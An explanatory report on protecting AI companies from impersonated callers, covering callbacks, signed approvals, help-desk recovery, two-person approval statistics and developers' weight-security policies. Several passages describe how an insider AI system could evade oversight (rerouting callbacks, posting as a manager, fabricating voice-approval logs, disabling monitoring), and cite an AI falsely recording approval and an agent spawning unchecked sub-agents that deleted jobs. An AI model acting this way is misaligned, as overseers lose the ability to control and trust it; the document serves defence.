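Each of the usual checks relies on something an impostor should not have, such as a phone number, a secret or a cryptographic key.

| Check | What it assumes | Where it fails | If the caller is an AI system inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to a number on file | Only the real person answers that number | Someone has taken over the number or changed the file | Fails if the system can edit the directory or reroute calls |
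| Agreed code phrase | Only two people know it | Someone overheard it or tricked one of them into saying it | Fails if the phrase is in any message or transcript the system can read |
| Challenge question | Only the real person knows the answer | The answer is online or in stolen data | Weak, because the system may have read the person's email |
| Caller-ID authentication | The right number means the right caller | Someone else is using the line, or the call arrives unsigned | Fails if the system can call from a company number |
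| Meeting in person | The operator knows the person or can check their identity | The visitor is a stranger with a good story | Works, unless the system has already deceived the visitor |
| Cryptographic challenge | Only the real person can use the key | Someone steals the key or registers a false one | Works if the system can't use the key or change the list of registered keys |

In a callback, the employee hangs up and rings a number the company already has. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) tells help desks never to reset a caller's password without a callback. The check relies on the number, so the employee doesn't need to recognise the voice that answers. But criminals can take over a number, and a callback would then reach the impostor. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory about a criminal group, describes how members persuaded mobile carriers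 to move a victim's number to a SIM card they controlled.

The Ferrari executive's question about a book worked because the caller had no answer ready. Standard questions are much weaker. *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt et al., 2025) advises help desks not to rely on dates of birth, school names, supervisors' names or the last four digits of a social security number. According to Mandiant, the extortion group ShinyHunters already has employee numbers and social security numbers from earlier thefts. Members of Scattered Spider sometimes called a help desk just to learn what it required for a password reset, then made more calls to collect that information.

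A code phrase is a secret that two people agree on in advance. Astranova and Issa recommend that executives and other critical staff choose theirs outside company systems, so that an intruder can't find it there. Each use exposes the phrase to anyone on the line and to any software transcribing the call, so the two people should then choose a new one. The caller should always be the one to say the phrase, because an impostor could otherwise pretend to have forgotten it and ask for a reminder.

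Caller-ID authentication addresses faked numbers. Under the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's phone company checks it. At the highest level, the signature means the caller's phone company knows its customer and the customer is entitled to use the number. It doesn't identify the person speaking, and calls that pass through older networks can lose it. Faked numbers are still a problem. Big I New York's *DFS Warns About ‘Vishing’ Cybersecurity Attacks* relays a state regulator's warning about callers who pose as a company's IT help desk and fake the number on the display. A failed check is a good reason for suspicion, but a successful one should not count as approval.

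Meeting in person rules out a cloned voice, but the operator still has to know who the visitor is. TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign* reports that people posing as IT technicians tried to enter offices and copy data to USB drives. Google thinks the visitors may be connected to a group that was phoning staff at law firms.

### A signed approval, step by step

In a cryptographic challenge, a server sends a random number and the person's device returns a signature that only their key could have made. This proves who is responding. A signed approval also ties that person to one exact action.

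A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key makes signatures and stays inside a small hardware device. The server has the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Suppose a caller asks an administrator to let an account called research-agent-7 read a store of model weights until 6 p.m.

1. The administrator enters the request, and the approval server writes out the exact action, $m$. This includes the account, the permission, the store and the time at which access ends.
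2. The server generates a new random number, $n$, and calculates a challenge, $c = H(m, n)$. Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string. Changing one character of the action produces a completely different challenge.
3. The administrator's device displays the action. The administrator reads it and, if it is right, enters a PIN and touches the hardware key.
4. The hardware key signs the challenge with the private key $k$, giving $\text{Sign}_k(c)$.
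5. The server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that $n$ is recent and unused, and that this administrator may approve this action. It then carries out $m$ and nothing else.

Cloning a voice doesn't help here, because none of these steps depends on how anyone sounds. The caller can't make the signature. They also can't reuse an old one, because $n$ has changed, or apply it to another action, because $m$ would be different.

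The caller can still persuade the administrator to sign. If the caller says in the manager's voice that a safety test needs the weights tonight, the administrator may approve the request in good faith. The signature will be genuine, but it proves only who approved what, not that the stated reason was true.

The company can reduce this risk by requiring the manager to sign the request too. The administrator can then notice that the manager's signature is missing, however much the caller sounds like the manager. This wouldn't stop a caller who had deceived the manager first. For example, Fideuram's payment order did come from its chairman, who could have signed it.

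The display in step 3 is another weak point. Most hardware keys have no screen, so the administrator has to trust what the computer shows. Malicious software, or an AI agent that controls the computer, could show a harmless action while sending the key a different one to sign. A separate device with its own screen is safer if it displays the text it signs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) recommends that administrators do privileged work on dedicated computers with no email or web browsing, which makes such tampering less likely.

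The description also has to make sense to the person reading it. An administrator who sees only "apply change 4471" has to rely on the caller to explain what that change does.

### Signing in is not the same as approving an action

Many companies already use hardware keys for signing in. These keys are based on a set of standards called FIDO2, as are passkeys, which work similarly but can be stored on a phone or laptop. WebAuthn is the part of FIDO2 that lets a website request a signature through the browser.

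At sign-in, the website sends a random challenge. The browser adds the address of the site the user is on, and the device signs both. Each key pair works only for the site that registered it, so a fake login page at another address can't get a signature that the real site would accept.

One-time codes don't have this protection. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion group whose hired callers posed as IT staff and sent employees to fake login pages. The callers often claimed that the employee had to switch to passkeys, which would have defeated the fake page. As an employee typed a password, the group entered it on the real site. When the site required a code or a tap on the phone, the employee supplied that too, thinking it was part of the set-up. The group then registered its own device on the account.

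FIDO2 protects only the start of a session. After sign-in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the user until the session ends. Larsen and colleagues found that BlackFile reused captured cookies to copy files. Someone with an administrator's cookie could also change a monitoring setting if the control panel required only the cookie. Requiring a separate signature for each change would prevent this.

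The same hardware key can serve for both sign-ins and approvals because the server chooses the challenge. For a sign-in, the server sends a random number, and for an approval, it sends the value calculated from the action. The browser's ordinary prompt doesn't display the action, so the company's own software has to. An approval that only asks the administrator to sign in again proves that they were present, but not that they agreed to a particular change.

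### Help desks and account recovery

People lose their keys, and someone then has to restore their access. If a phone call is enough, an attacker doesn't need the key. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating the login and a 5% chance of talking the help desk into a reset. An attacker who tries both gets in about 5% of the time, so a stronger login would make almost no difference.

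Several large companies have learned this recently:

- **Clorox.** Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) covers the company's suit against Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over an attack in 2023. In transcripts included in the suit, a caller says he has no password and the agent offers him one without checking who he is. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services, which it performed reasonably.
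- **Marks & Spencer.** The British retailer's chairman told a parliamentary committee that intruders got in on April 17, 2025 through a "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company detected them two days later.
- **Co-op.** Information Security Buzz, citing Reuters, reports that the attackers used social engineering to reset an employee's password before entering the British retailer's network.
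- **Odido.** Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, describes a breach at this Dutch phone company that exposed more than six million people. It began with a call to a customer support agent, whose login details the hacker captured on a fake page.

Callers also pose as the help desk, so Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* recommends that staff and the help desk each verify the other. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026) describes a campaign of such calls against dozens of US financial institutions in the summer of 2026. Google attributes it to the group that had run BlackFile and announced in May that it was shutting down "under this name". The callers rang employees on their personal mobiles, which kept the calls away from the companies' security tools.

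Few of these attacks seem to have needed a voice clone. Dutch police published a reconstruction of the Odido call with the hacker's real voice, and Whittaker writes that the top voice-phishing hackers don't use AI. However, McWalters (2026) says in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* that attackers call help desks using clones of executives' voices, but names no victims. They may both be right, because a help-desk agent at a large company rarely knows an employee's voice, so an impostor only has to sound plausible. A clone is more useful if the caller claims to be an executive whom everyone has heard speak.

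After the attacks on retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, as reported in the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*. ElAhdan and colleagues set out a detailed procedure:

1. The agent starts a video call, and the employee holds a company badge or government ID next to their face.
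2. The agent compares the face with the ID and with the photo in the company's own records, and checks the name.
3. The agent looks at the employee's calendar and normally refuses the request if they are marked as away.
4. For a high-risk change, the agent also calls the number on file or asks the employee's manager through a verified company channel.

If the caller claims to work for a supplier, the agent ends the call and contacts the supplier's account manager using details already on file.

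ElAhdan and colleagues called live video the most reliable way to identify a caller. Four months later, their employer, Mandiant, described checking an ID on video as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk. The more cautious description seems right, because software can replace a face during a live call and photos of people's IDs are not secret. Whittaker's newsletter reported in September 2026 that a single breach had exposed more than 150 million US and Canadian driver's licence photos. The suggested fallback, a selfie with an ID and a note of the date and time, is weaker still, because an image generator could produce one. It would be better to require an in-person visit from any operator who can copy model weights or turn off monitoring.

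It is better still to make recovery rare. NIST says that organisations should encourage every user to have at least two ways of signing in, so that losing one key doesn't lock them out. Adding a new key normally requires signing in with an existing one of suitable strength. If the user has lost everything, NIST recognises four general methods of recovery:

- a code that the user stored offline in advance, with at least 64 random bits
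- a code that the organisation sends to an address on file
- a code that it sends to a trusted contact
- a repeat of the original identity check

A 64-bit code has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, far too many to guess. But a caller could still persuade the person who holds the code to read it aloud.

NIST also requires the organisation to notify the user of any account recovery so that the real owner can object, but the warning may come too late. McWalters reports that the median time between a break-in and the intruder handing access to another attacker fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. The notification would be much more useful if a replacement key had to go through a waiting period before it could approve anything dangerous.

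A good procedure can also fail when attackers keep calling. If each help-desk agent independently has a 5% chance of skipping the identity check, someone who makes 20 calls has a 64% chance of reaching at least one who skips it ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Reset software should therefore block the reset until the agent has recorded a completed check. McWalters adds that many help desks reward agents for short calls, and advises companies to drop that target for requests that involve identity.

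### When the caller may be inside the company

Most of this guidance assumes that the caller is an outsider. Astranova and Issa suggest asking a caller whose identity is in doubt to send an email or a company chat message, and Google Cloud accepts confirmation through a known corporate email address. These checks are sensible when the caller has only a phone, but they may be useless against an AI system that already works inside the company's email and chat.

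Human intruders have gained access to the channels that staff might use to verify a request. According to the FBI, members of Scattered Spider searched victims' Slack, Teams and email for signs that anyone had noticed them, and often joined the calls in which staff planned their response. BlackFile sent extortion messages from hijacked company email and Teams accounts.

A separate-channel check helps only if the suspected system can't tamper with the second channel. If it can edit the staff directory, it can put its own number next to the manager's name before it calls, and the callback will reach it instead of the manager. If it can administer the company's internet telephony, it can redirect even a call to the correct number. A reply in company chat proves little if the system can post from the manager's account.

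One administrator account may control a company's phone system, chat and directory, even though they look like three independent sources to an employee. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of controlling the phone system and a 10% chance of controlling chat. If the two are independent, it controls both 1% of the time. If the same account runs both, it controls both 10% of the time, and confirming a phone call over chat adds no protection.

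A system that can read old messages and meeting transcripts may know the code phrase and the answer to a personal question. Even a conversation with the right person is unsafe if someone controls the line. In 2024, IBM demonstrated software that could replace a bank account number during a live call using a clone of the speaker's voice, according to Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls*.

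Some low-tech checks work better against an insider AI system. The operator can walk to the colleague's desk, or use a personal mobile to call a number from a printed list. The call should go over the ordinary mobile network, not a company app. A personal phone is normally a security problem because the company can't monitor it, but here its separation from company systems is useful.

A signed approval also works if the AI system can't administer the approval server, control the device that displays the action or add keys to the list of registered operators. The company should check this before an incident by listing every system its AI agents can write to. During an incident, staff would have to look up those permissions on systems they might no longer trust.

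### Why a spoken command should not authorise an AI agent

Staff also give instructions to AI agents by voice, so an agent may receive a command in what sounds like an operator's voice. The voice could come from the operator, a recording, a clone on a conference call or another AI system. Speaker verification doesn't solve this because clones often pass it, and NIST bans voice comparison for authentication.

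Even a genuine voice doesn't show that the speaker meant to give an order. An operator in a meeting might say "we could just turn the logging off" while explaining why that would be a bad idea. An agent listening to the meeting might treat the remark as an instruction, especially if logging was getting in the way of its task.

An agent that decides for itself whether it heard permission also has a conflict of interest, because the only evidence of approval may come from the system that requested it. In the simulated cybersecurity job described earlier, Gemini falsely recorded that its manager had approved procedures she had never seen. An agent could just as easily invent a log entry that reads "approved by voice".

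An agent can reasonably act on a spoken request to find a document or summarise a meeting. If a request would change permissions, monitoring, deployment or access to weights, the agent should only be able to submit it. The server that controls the permission should wait for a signed approval before allowing the change, and the agent should have no way to bypass that step.

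## Limiting what one deceived employee can do

Identity checks and signed approvals can't stop a harmful request once a caller has deceived someone with the authority to make it. Fideuram's chairman, for example, ordered the transfers himself.

A company can limit the damage even when a caller deceives an employee. It can reduce each employee's authority, require approval from a second person who hasn't heard the caller's story, delay the action, cap its size or make it easy to undo. Like a separate-channel check, these limits work whoever is calling.

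### Reducing the power before anyone calls

Least privilege means giving each person and each piece of software only the access their work requires. An employee who has no access to a model's weights can't be talked into copying them. RAND noted in 2024 that staff use model weights constantly but that most of this work doesn't require free access to the full files. For example, a researcher can try prompts on an unreleased model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

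Standing access, which is always switched on, is especially useful to a deceptive caller. If an employee has to request access each time, the request creates a record and gives somebody a chance to object. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

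Limits on outbound data help because frontier models are large. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, its developer caps outbound traffic at 10 megabytes per second, and each approval expires after an hour. One deceived employee could then release at most 36 gigabytes, or 1.8% of the model, and a thief would need 56 such approvals to get all of it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the company's own caps as preliminary. Anthropic has since set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

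A cap on data transfers does little to protect know-how, because a researcher who explains a training method to a fake colleague moves almost no data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some of the techniques behind a model.

A waiting period gives the real manager time to discover that someone has used their name. Suppose the company notifies managers of every request made on their authority, and a manager has a 70% chance of seeing the notice on any working day. The chance that the manager still hasn't seen it is 30% after one day and 9% after two. Without the notice, waiting might achieve very little, since a week passed at Arup before anyone checked. An AI system that can read the company calendar could wait to make its request until just before the manager goes on holiday, so the notice should also go to a deputy.

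These measures suit some powers better than others:

| Power | Everyday limit | What the second approver confirms | Delay or cap | If the approval was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model weights | Staff use the model through an interface | With the project lead, that the work needs the files themselves | Access ends within hours; low cap on outbound data | Nobody can recall a copy that has left |
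| Changing monitoring | People who run an agent can't change its monitoring | With the monitoring team, that the stated fault or test is real | The change expires by itself; a separate log keeps running | Staff can restore the setting but not the missing records |
| Resetting credentials | The ordinary help desk can't reset an operator's key | In person, that the employee asked for the reset | The new key can't approve dangerous actions for two days | Staff can revoke the key and review its use |
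| Deploying a model | The team that built it can't release it alone | With the safety team, that testing is complete | A small group of users gets it first | Staff can withdraw it, but not what it has already done |

Changes to monitoring need particular care because they can hide their own effects. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an accidental example. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the contractors who gave Anthropic human feedback ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, and nobody noticed for eleven months. An operator who made a similar change for a fake manager could leave the company equally unaware of its effects. If monitoring exemptions expire after a day, someone has to request each renewal, which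 gives the company another chance to notice that the request makes no sense.

Least privilege also has to cover the software that employees start. In an incident described in the same commentary, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the damage, because it wasn't monitoring the employee's AI use or the extra agents. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. If a caller can persuade an employee to start an agent like this, the agent's permissions matter more than the employee's.

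### When two approvers make the same mistake

Two-person approval requires two authorised people to approve an action before it happens. Suppose a false story has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them. If their mistakes are independent, it has a 1% chance ($0.1 \times 0.1$) of deceiving both.

Two colleagues who hear the same story are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The correlation $r$ measures how closely their mistakes coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the same stories always deceive both people. The chance that both fail is

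$$P(\text{both deceived}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The formula works as if the second approver copies the first with probability $r$ and otherwise judges the request alone. Once the first has been deceived, the second fails with probability $r + (1-r)p$. Multiplying this by $p$ gives the formula. At $r = 0.5$, the second approver has a 55% chance of repeating the first one's mistake, although the story would deceive them only 10% of the time overall.

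| Chance of deceiving each person | Correlation | Chance of deceiving both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |

In the 5.5% case, training that halves how often each employee is deceived would lower the joint failure rate to 2.6%. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 without changing their individual error rates would lower it to 1.9%. In this example, making the two checks more independent helps more than halving each person's error rate.

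The value of $p$ may be much higher than 10%. A third of the secretaries whom Figueiredo and colleagues warned most strongly still gave information to the automated caller. At that rate, two approvers would both fail 11% of the time if their failures were independent, and 22% of the time if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

Two approvers' mistakes can be correlated in several ways. One fake caller may ring both approvers, or put them on the same conference call, where each hears the other accept the story. Perhaps more often, the caller needs to deceive only the first approver, who then repeats the lie in good faith ("I've just spoken to her, it's for tonight's safety test"). The second approver hears it from a trusted colleague whose voice is genuine. Seniority can have the same effect. A junior engineer may approve a director's request without reading it, assuming the director has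 checked it, while the director may be just as lax because somebody else has to approve it too.

To keep the checks separate, the second approver should not report to the first, should get the exact action and written reason from the approval system, and should decide before the two discuss it. They should also check the reason at its source. If the reason is tonight's safety test, they should reach the person who runs safety tests through contact details they already have, and ask whether the test exists and whether it needs the weights. Rereading the first approver's explanation doesn't verify it, however detailed it is. If an AI system could have written the test schedule, talking to the person who runs the tests gives better evidence than the schedule.

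The system should also choose the second approver. Suppose ten people are eligible, each with an independent 10% chance of being deceived, and the first approver can ask them one by one until somebody agrees. The chance that at least one agrees is 65% ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). If the first approver also has a 10% chance of being deceived, the chance that both approvals fail rises from 1% to 6.5%. A refusal should therefore put the request on hold until someone has investigated it, instead of sending it to the next person on the list.

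An AI reviewer is a poor second approver when the request may come from an AI system. If both run on the same model, they may have the same flaw, and the requesting system may be able to predict which explanations the reviewer will accept. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and it seems sensible to limit AI review to changes like these. For access to weights or a change to monitoring, both approvers should be people.

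### What AI developers say they do

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the first level as protection against amateurs, the third as protection against cybercrime groups or insiders, and the fifth as protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. The levels, like the study's ratings of attacks, are based largely on expert judgment.

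In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme by proposing five similar levels for protecting know-how. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for SL5, the highest level, which they want AI companies to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. Two people would have to authorise critical operations involving the most capable models. For operations involving weights, at least one of them would have to come from the most strictly vetted class of staff. The draft also adopts a NIST control under which organisations consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Rotation should also make it harder for a caller to prepare a story for a particular pair.

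Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defences against states to work against such a model too, but leave measures specific to this threat for later drafts.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own approvals. In its May 2025 account, the company says that any employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's authorisation at the time. The access then expires automatically. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that the rule also covers "other sensitive resources", but it does not list them publicly, so it is unclear whether they include monitoring settings. This matters because an AI system trying to reduce oversight may have more use for those settings than for a copy of its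 weights.

The same policy leaves out the people a caller would most want to reach. Anthropic designed these protections to stop most criminals and basic insiders, but not "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defines as those with persistent access to systems that process weights or the ability to request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill or malice, it can include a deceived operator. Two-person approval should still help in such a case, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would be sufficient.

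OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval, detailed logging and multi-factor authentication among the controls on unreleased weights. It offers these as examples and doesn't explain who approves what, or how the second person checks a request. OpenAI also says it validates its security through outside audits and red teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems, but the framework gives no results from either.

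Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for model weights once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the level for misuse risks is now "2+", RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google may accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every company reasoned this way, security could stay at the industry's current level.

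*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly RAND's third level. Readers can infer little from this about any particular approval process. A company with strong network defences can still let two people in the same meeting approve a change because their boss seemed to be on the call.

Disclosed incidents are better evidence of how controls work in practice than policies are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so the strictest controls may have worked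 as intended, but the contractors didn't need the weights to use the model.

The August risk report again lists two-party approval among ten controls on weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten and didn't say which six. The redaction is reasonable because the details could help an attacker, but it keeps outsiders from knowing whether the approval rule has important exceptions. In 2025 the company acknowledged that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

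Some of the most relevant work is unfinished. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It has until July 2027 to complete "a strong majority" of a list of broader security improvements. In October 2026 it reported that it had built a prototype of a highly isolated research environment and begun putting the necessary controls into production. This is real progress, since in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, but a prototype doesn't yet protect the main systems.

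### Emergencies and shutdown

Requiring two people to approve an action takes time, and one of them may be asleep. If each approver independently has a 90% chance of answering at night, both will answer 81% of the time. With four people on call, at least two will answer 99.6% of the time. A larger pool solves most of the availability problem, provided the approval system still contacts approvers itself and treats a refusal as final.

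Some emergencies can't wait for a second person's approval. Under the NIST control on dual authorisation, organisations should consider the risk of requiring it when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An AI company can handle this by requiring less approval to restrict a system than to expand what it can do. One operator should be able to pause an agent, revoke its credentials or disconnect it from the internet on suspicion alone. Restarting it or giving it wider access should require two people's approval and a verified reason.

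This asymmetry also limits what a caller can gain by posing as an executive and claiming an emergency. The caller can get one person to stop something, but not to loosen a restriction. A false shutdown may be expensive, but the company can usually reverse it.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its research systems. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that something is wrong.

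A caller imitating a research lead could still attack this rule by persuading the team that the alarm is false, and could plausibly do so by saying "That's my test, ignore it." The team should accept this only after finding the test in records that the flagged system can't edit, or after speaking to the research lead through a separate channel. People sometimes dismiss alarms too readily. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

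Shutting down an AI system can be harmful if the system does protective work. OpenAI expects models to carry out most security work soon, including defence against other models. If one operator can switch off the model that monitors the others, a caller impersonating an executive could trick that operator into doing so. When a monitoring system stops, the agents it monitors should therefore stop too, or lose access to anything sensitive. The operator can then still act alone, and the caller gains only a disruption.

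### Approval fatigue

People who approve hundreds of harmless requests eventually stop reading them, as Anthropic describes in its February report. The company's coding agent usually asks a person before running a command that isn't on that person's approved list. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

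These reviewers were checking an agent's routine work. Someone asked to release model weights would presumably pay more attention, but only if such requests are unusual. Staff who have to approve access to weights 40 times a day may start doing it by reflex.

A company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting software approve low-risk actions within fixed limits and reserving two-person approval for the few that could do lasting damage. If one job produces dozens of requests a week, its permissions probably need redesigning. Approving a whole category of future actions at once would also reduce requests, but it would let a caller gain much more from a single deception.

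### Drills and the right to refuse

A company can run a drill to estimate how often its approvers would grant a false request. With management's agreement, testers request something harmless under false pretences, such as access to a dummy file labelled as model weights. If three of 20 approvers grant the request, the estimated failure rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36% (95% Wilson interval). A drill this small can't show that the company is safe, though it can expose a serious weakness.

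Drills should test pairs of approvers as well as individuals. Suppose 100 pairs each receive a false request, 10% of the people in each role approve it, and both members approve it in five pairs. Independent mistakes would produce only about one such pair. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$r = \frac{0.05 - 0.1^2}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.44$$

The company then knows that its approvers are copying each other or relying on the same information. It can separate their briefings, repeat the drill and see whether the figure falls.

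Some drill calls should use an ordinary voice and others a clone made with the speaker's consent, so that the company can compare the two, which Mandiant's test did not allow. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when. The company should not punish anyone for failing one, because people who fear punishment may also hide a real mistake, and a quick report from a deceived employee may be the company's best chance to limit the damage. It should also practise an emergency shutdown and the slower restart, preferably without its usual chat system.

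A rule against acting on a voice is only useful if a junior employee can apply it to the chief executive. The company should put in writing that anyone may refuse or delay a spoken request, whoever seems to be making it, and that no one will be penalized for making a real executive wait. A prepared reply, such as "I'll enter the request now, and you'll get the approval prompt on your device," also helps employees protect the company without accusing anyone, as the secretaries in Figueiredo's experiment did when they offered to transfer the call.

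Executives have to follow the procedure themselves. If a chief executive regularly phones administrators to get urgent changes made without the second approval, staff will learn to treat such calls as normal, including one from an impostor.
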